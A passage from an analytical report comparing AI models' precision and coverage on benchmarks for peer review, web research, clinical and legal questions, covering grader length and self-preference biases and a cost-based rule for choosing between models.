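| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4 | 37.7 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 4.2 |
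| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 29.7 | 43.7 | 60.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 32.0 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 41.5 | 56.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 26.6 | 41.4 | 62.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.6 | 22.6 | 35.8 | 55.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 13.9 | 22.6 | 36.0 | 3.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the best F1, but GPT-5.2 beats it on F0.5, 65.8 to 63.3. GPT-5.2 scores higher when b is below about 0.64. GPT-5.4 rises from tenth on F1 to a tie for third on F0.5. An author with a day before a deadline might prefer the GPT models because nearly all the points they raise are worth reading, while an author with a month to revise might prefer Claude Opus because it finds more of what human reviewers will object to.

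For seven of the twelve models, some other model scores higher on both precision and coverage. The five that remain are the two Claude Opus models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Kim and colleagues correctly describe Gemini 3.0 Pro as having lower precision but higher coverage than GPT-5.4. However, both Claude Opus models beat Gemini 3.0 Pro on both measures, so on this test no trade-off between precision and coverage would favour it.

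### How far to trust the peer-review figures

The precision scores are probably too high. The judge rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and supported by evidence, while the scientists passed 60.0%. The scientists rated only 86.2% as correct, so it is hard to believe that 88.9% met all three criteria.

The judge's pass rates also exceeded the scientists' by different amounts for different models: 29 points for GPT-5.2, 22 for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 3 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. As a result, the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini was 36 points by the judge's ratings but 10 by the scientists'. GPT-5.2 would still lead Opus 4.5 on F0.5 if the scientists' pass rates were used, but only by about 51 to 49. The precision scores seem reliable for ranking the three models but not for measuring the gaps between them.

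Kim and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with a scientist about as often as a second scientist did, but judges who agree that often on single ratings can still make mistakes that mostly run in one direction. When the researchers studied GPT-5.4 as a judge, they found that it sometimes accepted criticisms because they sounded technical. In one case, it agreed that a paper's statistical method was inconsistent, when the method was a standard shortcut. Of the 13 wrong criticisms it accepted, 10 came from AI reviewers.

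The coverage scores look low partly because of the five-item limit. The lists contain ten human criticisms per paper on average, so five criticisms that each matched a different one would cover only half. GPT-5.4 didn't use its full allowance. If it had written as many criticisms as Claude Opus 4.7 and matched the list at the same rate, its coverage would have been about 35% instead of 27%, which would close two thirds of the gap between the two models.

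Kim and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with a limit of 15 criticisms per paper. It made 7.4 per paper, its coverage rose to 42.3%, and its precision rose slightly, to 95.5%. Both scores were higher than those of any model in the table. This shows that GPT-5.4 could make more good criticisms than it did in the original run. It isn't evidence that GPT-5.4 is the best reviewer, because Kim and colleagues didn't run the other models with the same limit.

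Human reviewers would not score well on this measure of coverage either. On average, one human reviewer raised 26% of the points that another raised about the same paper, and one AI model raised 27%. A model with 39% coverage therefore did not necessarily miss 61% of what any competent reviewer would have seen.

### VibeSearchBench: a different pattern in web research

On *VibeSearchBench* (2026), a test of web research, the GPT and Gemini models have nearly the opposite profiles. The test contains 200 tasks in Chinese and English, in which a simulated user starts with a vague request and reveals what they want only as the conversation goes on. At the end, the model lists its findings as short statements that each link two things, and a judge model compares them with a reference list of about 300 such statements. Coverage is the share of the reference statements that the model's list conveys,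 and precision is the share of the model's statements that helped cover a reference statement.

These are the results with OpenClaw, a widely used program for running AI agents:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.9 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.4 | 33.3 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.2 | 26.6 | 26.2 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 28.5 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.4 | 20.2 | 23.6 |
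| Qwen3.5 397B | 23.0 | 25.4 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest precision and the lowest coverage, while GPT-5.4 has the lowest precision. Gemini's coverage may be low because it rarely opened web pages and relied on the snippets in search results. On everyday tasks, it covered 34% of the reference statements when it opened at least one page and 22% when it opened none.

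GPT-5.4 often produced so much text that it ran out of working memory and had to replace the conversation so far with a summary. This happened in 72% of its runs in a simpler agent program. Its F1 was 0.25 in runs where it never summarized and 0.12 in runs where it did at least twice. Harder tasks probably need more summaries, so lost information may not explain the whole drop. Still, GPT-5.4's results here depend partly on how it manages a long search, and could be quite different on a question it can answer in one go.

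### Does a developer's profile stay the same?

The next table compares one model from each of the three large American developers on seven tests. Each cell gives a score for precision and then one for coverage, in percent. The scores are comparable only within a row, because each test measures something different.

| Test | What the first number measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
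| FactRBench | claims the web supports | GPT-4o: 83 / 52 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 80 / 48 | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 83 / 49 |
| FACTS Multimodal | answers with no contradiction | GPT-5: 65 / 60 | Claude Opus 4.5: 51 / 62 | Gemini 3 Pro: 57 / 68 |
| PeerReview Bench | criticisms a judge passes | GPT-5.2: 89 / 32 | Claude Opus 4.5: 75 / 38 | Gemini 3.0 Pro: 53 / 38 |
| VibeSearchBench | statements that match the list | GPT-5.4: 21 / 24 | Claude Opus 4.6: 27 / 37 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 34 / 20 |
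| Formula 1, English | claims the race data support | GPT-5.5: 86 / 53 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 90 / 73 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 82 / 47 |
| GAMUT | listed points not contradicted | GPT-5.4: 96 / 40 | Claude Opus 4.8: 97 / 45 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 96 / 55 |
| BRIE | claims in the reference answer | GPT-5.4: 57 / 72 | Claude Opus 4.7: 43 / 79 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 64 / 73 |

No developer's model leads in every row on either precision or coverage. OpenAI's has the highest precision in three rows, and Anthropic's and Google's each have the highest in two. These differences might reflect the developers' general approaches, but three simpler explanations are worth checking first.

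Results differ between versions within a model family. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest points on GAMUT, but *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* reports a contradiction rate twice as high for Opus 4.6, higher than the rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8's low rate therefore doesn't extend to all Claude models. On PeerReview Bench, coverage fell from 38% for Gemini 3.0 Pro to 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 5 points higher than GPT-5.2 on precision but 6 points lower on coverage.

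The task matters at least as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage of all the models on GAMUT, which asks questions about photographs, and the worst on both PeerReview Bench and VibeSearchBench, which require working through files or web pages. In *ListQA* (2026), where the answers are lists of facts, its precision and coverage were nearly equal, at 64% and 60%. Santillana found that scores also varied by task within a single set of data. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a precision of 0.82 and coverage of 0.76 when it explained one racing tactic in English, but 0.49 and 0.42 when it summarized a whole race.

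Differences in scoring explain much of the remaining variation. GPT-5.4's precision was 94% on PeerReview Bench and 21% on VibeSearchBench, mainly because PeerReview Bench accepts any good criticism, while VibeSearchBench accepts only what is on its list. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision on BRIE may be high partly because it wrote the reference answers, which its other answers are likely to resemble in length and choice of detail.

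FACTS and GAMUT also count contradictions differently, which may partly explain why Claude does badly on one and well on the other. FACTS fails the whole answer for any contradiction, while GAMUT penalizes only contradictions of listed points, so extra detail is riskier on FACTS.

Two patterns hold up fairly well after these checks. The first is that OpenAI's models tend to cover less. In the six tests after FactRBench, the OpenAI model never had the best coverage of the three in the table, and it had the lowest in four, although the gap on BRIE is too small to mean much. "Brief" describes these models better than "precise", because their precision was the lowest of the three on VibeSearchBench. GPT-5.4's results with a higher limit on criticisms suggest that part of this brevity is a default that users can change.

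Anthropic's models had the best coverage in all four tests where the model works from supplied material or searches for it, though their lead over Gemini on PeerReview Bench was less than a point. Gemini models led in the two tests with photographs and other images. This pattern by type of task is a more useful guide than a single label for each developer, but it rests on six tests, some of which included models from different generations.

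None of the seven tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model. These models may not match their predecessors' precision and coverage, given how much changed between Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro. On AA-Omniscience's short questions, Gemini 4 models decline to answer far more readily than Claude Fable 5.1 when they lack the answer, which suggests a change of direction at Google. That might make their long answers more cautious and less complete. Running the new models on an existing test would be the quickest way to find out. Liu and colleagues stored the web pages that FactRBench uses as evidence, so researchers can check new models' claims against the same pages they used for older models. PeerReview Bench can also test new models without new ratings from scientists.

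## Whether graders can tell accuracy from completeness

A precision-coverage profile is informative only if graders judge accuracy and completeness independently. If they rate an answer as more accurate just because it is more complete, the accuracy score partly measures completeness, and a model that gives short, correct answers looks unreliable. The risk is greatest when one person or judge model reads a whole answer and then rates both qualities.

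### Real-POCQi: physicians compare four systems

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The test, Real-POCQi, has 620 questions that US physicians in 30 specialties had typed into OpenEvidence. One question was how soon after delivery to recheck the blood sugar of patients with prediabetes.

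The graders were 149 practising physicians, who received questions in their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side in random order, in the same format and without the systems' names. On each of five dimensions (accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness), they could rate one answer much better or somewhat better, or the two about equal. This produced 1,156 pairwise ratings. Two thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the rest also saw the citations.

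The main score is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. These are the results from the physicians who saw only the text:

| System | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +30.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence is clearly first and GPT-5.5 clearly last on both accuracy and completeness. The differences between Claude and Gemini are well within the margins of error, so the two measures give essentially the same ranking.

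One explanation is that OpenEvidence is better at everything. But GPT-5.5 also wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairs, while the other three systems wrote answers of similar length. Feng and colleagues therefore split the results by whether a system's answer was the longer or the shorter of the two, this time including the physicians who saw citations:

| System | Accuracy, longer | Accuracy, shorter | Completeness, longer | Completeness, shorter |
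|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +54.6 | +12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 | +16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 | +18.4 | −37.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 | +29.2 | −41.4 |

Every system won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was longer, although only OpenEvidence's lead is statistically significant. Length affected completeness about two to three times as much as accuracy, so the physicians did not treat the two as the same. Still, the effect on accuracy was 19 to 32 points.

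That is enough to explain most of GPT-5.5's poor accuracy score. If Claude and Gemini had written the shorter answer in 83.4% of their pairs, their accuracy scores would have been about −16 and −20, compared with about −19 for GPT-5.5 on the same pooled data. These estimates are rough because Claude and Gemini wrote the shorter answer mostly when compared with each other or with OpenEvidence, the strongest system, but often wrote the longer answer when compared with GPT-5.5.

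### Two readings of the length effect

The physicians may have given short answers lower accuracy ratings because the answers seemed to lack detail. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the ratings of separate qualities. The physicians took a median of 127 seconds to submit a comparison, which is too little time to check every claim in two answers.

The source-quality ratings also suggest a halo effect. Among physicians who saw only the text, OpenEvidence's biggest lead was on source quality (+38.8), although they couldn't see the citations. The ratings had some basis, since an answer can name a guideline in its text, but the physicians' general impression of the answers probably influenced them too. The paper's figures also contradict its description of source quality as the dimension least sensitive to length. The difference between longer and shorter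 answers was 25 points for OpenEvidence and 43 for Claude.

Alternatively, the longer answers may really have been more accurate, or at least have shown more correct reasoning. One question asks whether oral fluconazole, an antifungal drug, is contraindicated in pregnancy. If the risk depends on the dose, a one-word answer could mislead a doctor, so a specialist might reasonably rate a longer answer that explains the doses as more accurate. OpenEvidence also won on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one, so the physicians were not simply rewarding length.

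Both readings are probably partly right, but the study can't separate them because nobody checked the individual claims. GPT-5.5's −21.1 means physicians usually preferred the other answer on accuracy when they had a preference, but it doesn't mean GPT-5.5 made more false claims. Feng and colleagues have published the questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers could count the false claims in each answer and see whether the short ones contain more.

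The study has other limits. The questions came from OpenEvidence's platform, and doctors may ask other tools different kinds of questions. The company also emailed the surveys and paid the respondents, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. However, the authors have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, and their statistician did the analysis without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence also led among physicians without an account on its platform, and on 187 questions from HealthBench, though its accuracy lead on the HealthBench questions was smaller (+14.1).

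Agreement between physicians was modest. Two physicians who rated the same pair were within one step of each other on the five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, which is a lenient test of agreement. On a measure that corrects for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the dimensions and 0.09 for verifiability.

### Reversing which answer is longer

A more direct test is to change the length of the answers and ask the same experts again, as *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did with lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which the researchers set through the prompt. The better answer was also the longer one in almost every pair, and the lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time.

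Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their pairs again, after Claude had rewritten the weaker answer in each pair to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers were unchanged, but the lawyers chose them in 43.7% of the pairs, down from 70.3% originally.

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference went with length. If Q is the advantage from everything else and L is the advantage from being longer, then

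before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original preference above chance, with a wide confidence interval of roughly 43% to 94%. The estimate also relies on the assumption that the rewriting changed only length, which is unlikely because a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis. The experiment is still good evidence that experts' preferences depend heavily on length, but the lawyers gave an overall preference, so it doesn't show how length affects their view of accuracy alone.

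### Judge models and longer answers

Judge models also prefer longer responses, sometimes more strongly than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured this preference in spoken conversations at 12.9% among people and 17.3% among judge models.

Judges can recognize completeness, but many also favor length that adds nothing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested for both using two kinds of answer pair. In one, the longer answer had extra words but was no better, and in the other, the longer answer was complete while the shorter one was cut off. Three of the judges, including a Llama model, leaned towards the padded answers but also chose the complete answer over the truncated one 88% to 100% of the time. A Claude judge leaned slightly against padding and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

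*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests whether judges mistake completeness for accuracy in answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on the original pairs, where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. A judge that mostly picks the more detailed answer can therefore seem good at picking the correct one.

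The effect of length on a judge's reliability also depends on the task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that four judges generally became less accurate as outputs got longer on three of its six datasets. On another, where judges predicted people's subjective preferences, some became more accurate.

### Judge models and their own answers

Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same pairs as the physicians and asked for the same five ratings. Four systems can be compared two at a time in six ways, which gives 30 orderings across the five ratings. The published correlations imply that Gemini agreed with the physicians on 22 of the 30, Claude on 19, and GPT-5.5 on only 12. Combining the three judges gave 14, slightly below the 15 expected by chance.

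According to the paper, the judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system. GPT-5.5 and the combined panel can't have agreed on every dimension, because always putting OpenEvidence first would have matched at least 15 of the physicians' orderings, and each matched fewer. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, although the physicians had rated them the worst of the four. All the judges ran with minimal reasoning, so they might do better with more.

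The judges agreed with the physicians most on completeness, where both preferred longer answers. The judges' completeness grades may therefore be biased by an answer's length, and their accuracy grades by who wrote it.

In a follow-up with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* measured self-preference on the same 620 questions. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven models. Both ranks are for the same answer, so writing better answers does not count as self-preference. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight.

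Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, so the bias doesn't depend on that information. A more likely cause is that the judge and the model that wrote the answer make the same mistakes. If a model has learned the wrong dose for a drug, it will put that dose in its answer and then accept it when judging.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers reproduced four well-known studies of self-preference, but replaced the judge's own wrong answers with wrong answers from other models. The judges often preferred those too. On average, uncertainty about the right answer accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported effects lost statistical significance.

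Either cause has much the same effect on a leaderboard, because a model that can't detect its own errors will overrate its own accuracy. But the remedy depends on the cause, since hiding the models' names won't fix mistakes that the judge shares with the model it grades, while giving the judge reliable evidence might.

### LFQA-E: judging with a reference answer

A reference answer gives graders some evidence, but it isn't enough by itself to tell accuracy from completeness. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 questions in English and Chinese from Reddit and exams, with expert-checked reference answers and 7,323 pairs of answers to compare. They deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. Human annotators identified the key information in the reference, looked for it in both answers, and chose the better answer or declared a tie.

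| Method | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Three people with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 47.7% |
| FineSurE, a claim-based method using GPT-4o | 45.4% |

Excluding ties, the longer answer was better in only 43% of the English pairs and 57% of the Chinese pairs. A judge that favours length would make many mistakes on the English questions, though choosing the longer answer would often match the physicians' ratings in Real-POCQi.

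The models also rarely recognized ties. GPT-4o, the best of the seven tested on this, identified 9% of the English ties and 15% of the Chinese ones. A judge that picks a winner between two equally good answers must be choosing on something other than quality, which could easily be length or style.

Fan and colleagues looked at the mistakes of two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini. The most common were failing to identify the key points, which makes a completeness grade unreliable, and failing to mark down irrelevant or false details, which makes an accuracy grade unreliable. But LFQA-E combines accuracy and completeness in a single verdict, so its results can't show how often a judge confuses them.

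### Which method keeps the grades apart

Pairwise preference is good at ranking answers overall. In JudgmentBench, lawyers identified the better answer 66.9% of the time by comparing pairs and 54.2% of the time by scoring each answer with a rubric, and comparing took less than half as long. But pairwise preference is the weakest method for measuring precision and coverage separately. Much of its advantage in that study was associated with answer length, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much more severe when judges compared pairs than when they scored answers individually. Asking for separate accuracy and completeness preferences, as Feng and colleagues did, only partly helps. A preference also can't show how many claims are false, since the more accurate of two answers may still contain many errors.

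Holistic ratings, in which a grader scores one answer at a time on each quality, avoid direct comparisons between answers but not the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a stronger halo effect in human essay graders than in judge models. It measured how far marks on different criteria moved together beyond what the essays themselves explained. On one set of essays, the figure was 0.19 for the typical judge model and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37 for the models and 0.53 and 0.59 for the people. Agreement with human ratings therefore doesn't prove that a judge model separates accuracy from completeness, because the human ratings may not separate them either.

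A common remedy is to give the judge one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does to limit halo effects. However, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with single criteria than with the whole rubric at once. Making the criteria specific doesn't remove self-preference either. On coding tasks where a program could verify every criterion, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion in its own work as in an unrelated model's work. Such mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 judged 97% of all the criteria correctly.

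Graders separate accuracy from completeness best when they check claim by claim, because precision is the share of the answer's claims that are true, while coverage is the share of the reference set that the answer includes. In the GDPR example, a grader who read both answers quickly might rate the fuller answer, B, higher on accuracy as well as completeness, but one who checked each claim would find four false claims in B and none in A.

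This argument rests mainly on how the method works. FineSurE's low score on LFQA-E shows that breaking answers into claims doesn't guarantee good judgements, although that test required one overall verdict instead of separate grades for accuracy and completeness. Mistakes in splitting and checking claims can also affect both measures.

Evaluators could make the accuracy and completeness grades more independent by using a different grader for each. The accuracy grader would see claims from several answers in random order, with enough context to understand each claim, but would not know how long any answer was. The completeness grader would see the whole answer and the reference set. Using judge models from a different family than the models being tested would reduce self-preference, and having people check a sample against sources would show how much remained.

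## Choosing a model for medical, legal and other professional answers

When accuracy and completeness are graded separately and no model is best on both, the buyer has to judge how much worse a false claim is than an omission. That depends on who will read the answer and what they will do with it.

### Expected loss

One way to combine the figures is to estimate what a model's failures will cost per answer:

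expected loss = (cost of a false claim × rate of false claims) + (cost of an omission × rate of omissions) + cost of checking time

The three losses can be measured in money, hours or rough points, as long as they all use the same unit. The total should include checking time because the reader spends it even when the answer is perfect.

Published rates for two older models show how the rule works. On FACTS Multimodal, an image test that grades contradictions and coverage separately, GPT-5 contradicted something in 35.3% of its answers and failed on coverage in 40.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 41.2% and 32.3%. Per 100 answers, GPT-5 therefore gives 5.9 fewer answers with a contradiction but 7.8 more with a coverage failure. If both models' answers take the same time to check, GPT-5 is the better choice when a contradiction does more than about 1.3 times (7.8/5.9) as much harm as a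 coverage failure.

| Cost of a contradiction (coverage failure = 1) | GPT-5, loss per 100 answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro, loss per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| 1.3 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| 3 | 146.0 | 155.9 |

The break-even point is only as exact as the rates used to calculate it. If the true gap in contradictions were 3 points instead of 5.9, the break-even point would rise to 2.6. A buyer whose ratio is close to the break-even point might as well choose on price or speed, while one whose ratio is 5 or 0.5 has a fairly clear choice.

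### What sets the cost ratio

A false claim does little damage if the reader catches it in time, so its expected harm is the damage it would do if missed, multiplied by the chance that the reader misses it. The same calculation applies to an omission, using the chance that nobody notices the gap.

Suppose a false claim in a legal memo would do three times as much harm as a missing point. If the memo goes straight to a client who can't spot either problem, the ratio is 3, and a model with GPT-5's rates would be the better choice. If a lawyer reviews the memo first and catches 80% of the false claims but only 20% of the gaps, the ratio falls to (3 × 0.2)/(1 × 0.8), or 0.75, and a model with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates would be better.

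Reviewers can usually catch false claims more easily than omissions, so completeness tends to matter more in a draft that an expert will check. Accuracy matters more in a final answer that someone will act on directly.

A single omission, such as a drug interaction or a filing deadline, can also matter more than all the others combined. Buyers should count these critical omissions separately and give them more weight. Suppose that in 100 answers, model X leaves out 10 ordinary points and 4 critical ones, while model Y leaves out 25 ordinary points and 1 critical one. X has far fewer omissions, but if a critical omission counts 24 times as much as an ordinary one, X's weighted total is 106 and Y's is 49. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses this 24-to-1 ratio to weight severe medical harm against mild harm.

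### Should accuracy come first?

People tend to put accuracy first in high-stakes work, and there are good arguments for doing so. A false claim can lead people to do something harmful they would not otherwise have done, while an omission often leaves them no worse off than before they asked. For example, a doctor will probably look up a dose if the answer leaves it out, but may prescribe the wrong dose if the answer gives one.

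Courts also punish false claims. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. This is strong evidence that fabricated law is a serious problem. It doesn't show that fabricated law does more damage than missing law, because an opponent can expose an invented case by looking it up but may never notice a precedent that a brief left out.

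The main argument against putting accuracy first is that a model can avoid every false claim by saying nothing. Wu and colleagues included a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing for any patient. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. Text also gives no sign of what it omits, as BRIE points out about hospital records.

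For essential points, coverage probably matters as much as accuracy, since a client can miss a filing deadline whether the answer omits it or gets it wrong. For everything else, accuracy should probably come first, because few readers will notice that an extra fact is missing, but a false one could mislead them.

### Medicine

The largest of these studies of medical harm suggests that omissions are a bigger problem than harmful recommendations. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, NOHARM, from 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated how much each would help or harm the patient. Leaving out an action the patient needs is an error of omission, and recommending a harmful one is an error of commission. An error counts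 as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

The study tested 20 general and medical language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources. Their advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Under the expected-loss rule, a severe error of commission would have to count more than four times as much as a severe omission before commission accounted for most of the loss. Such a weighting is hard to justify because the physicians rated both kinds of error on the same scale of harm.

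Models still sometimes make harmful recommendations. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether treatment could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion after giving her other drugs.

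The reported share of omissions is probably too high. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without a reminder. The figures also measure the potential harm if a doctor treated the advice as complete, not injuries to real patients. Even so, the share would have to be much lower for harmful recommendations to be the main problem.

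The clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, which fits the physicians' preference for OpenEvidence in Real-POCQi. Wu and colleagues found no significant differences among the four tools, so these results support choosing a clinical tool, but not any particular one.

Clinicians also leave out important information. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from 2025 with Kenyan clinicians on 507 scenarios written by nurses. Family physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities without knowing its source. The clinicians averaged 2.58 for avoiding critical omissions, while the models averaged between 4.16 and 4.68. The clinicians averaged 3.68 for low likelihood of harm, and every model averaged at least 4.54.

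The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians. Just over half had less than a year's experience, and all of them wrote their answers by hand in a workshop. The study is good evidence that the models left out less than a group of mostly junior doctors did in a written exercise, but not that the models would give patients better care.

A small study from July 2026 shows why critical omissions should be counted separately. In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked five free chatbots 15 questions about rectal prolapse, a bowel condition. Specialists checked each answer for accuracy and compared it with a list of key points drawn mainly from clinical guidelines. Ten of the questions called for safety information that an answer must not leave out.

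| Chatbot | Fully accurate answers | Median completeness | Answers with critical omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 15 of 15 | 91.7% | 0 of 10 |
| Perplexity | 15 of 15 | 100.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 14 of 15 | 91.7% | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 of 15 | 90.0% | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 of 15 | 90.0% | 5 of 10 |

None of the 75 answers contained harmful advice. Gemini and DeepSeek had the same median completeness, but five of DeepSeek's answers had critical omissions, compared with one of Gemini's.

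The study is too small to rank the chatbots on critical omissions. Zhang and colleagues found a significant difference across the five as a group, but none between any two of them after correcting for multiple comparisons. With ten questions each, even a difference of five omissions to none would not be significant (p = 0.06) before correction. A chatbot with no critical omissions in ten answers could still have a true rate as high as 26%.

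### Law

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial legal research tools on more than 200 questions. It classed an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or a false claim that a source supported something, and as incomplete if it failed to address the question or to cite proper sources for its claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words |
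|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 |

Lexis+ AI hallucinated less often than Westlaw and gave fewer incomplete answers, so it was the better choice however a user weighs the two failures. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often failed to give a usable answer. Among complete answers, it hallucinated in roughly 45%, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw.

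Westlaw's longer answers explain some of its hallucinations. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words instead of 219 and made errors at the same rate per word, its hallucination rate would have risen from 21% to about 31%. That increase is a little under half of the gap between the two tools. Magesh and colleagues note that longer answers also take much more time to check, because a lawyer has to verify each statement and citation separately. One Westlaw answer said that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which it has no power to do.

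An answer that addressed the question and cited good sources could still count as accurate even if it left out an important exception, so "incomplete" here doesn't mean the same as low coverage. All these tools have probably changed a great deal since 2024.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools from the same two platforms on a task where omissions are easier to count. Each of the 1,647 questions asks whether a US state has a particular rule on unemployment insurance, such as whether it can deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment payments. The answer key came from a survey of state laws by US Department of Labor attorneys. STARA is a research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop.

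| Tool | Precision | Coverage | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 0.50 | 0.91 | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 | 97 |
| STARA | 0.76 | 0.87 | 181 |

The two commercial tools have opposite profiles. Westlaw AI found most of the rules but also reported many that the answer key did not contain, while Lexis+ AI missed most of them. Neither did well, since answering "yes" to every question would have earned a higher F1 than either. (Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query forced the researchers to cut most of the background from their questions.)

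Which of the two is better depends on whether anyone checks the answers. The published accuracy figures imply that Westlaw AI missed about 100 rules and Lexis+ AI about 500. A lawyer who used the answers unchecked would do better with Lexis+ AI if a false positive cost at least as much as a missed rule. (The break-even ratio is between about 0.8 and 1.0, because the paper's figures don't fully agree with one another.)

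A lawyer who opened the statute behind every "yes" would have about 1,200 to check from Westlaw AI and about 310 from Lexis+ AI. With about 880 extra checks, the lawyer would find about 380 more rules, or one for every two to three checks. That seems worth the effort, since the lawyer would otherwise have to search the state's laws to find a missed rule.

Other legal tests provide little information about omissions. Vals AI (2025) compared four AI products with lawyers on about 200 research questions. Accuracy made up half the score, source quality 40%, and presentation 10%, with no separate mark for completeness. LawNext (2025) reports that the products were 79% to 81% accurate and the lawyers 71%. These results suggest the products were competitive with lawyers at avoiding errors, but a firm worried about missed precedents would need another test.

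### Public services

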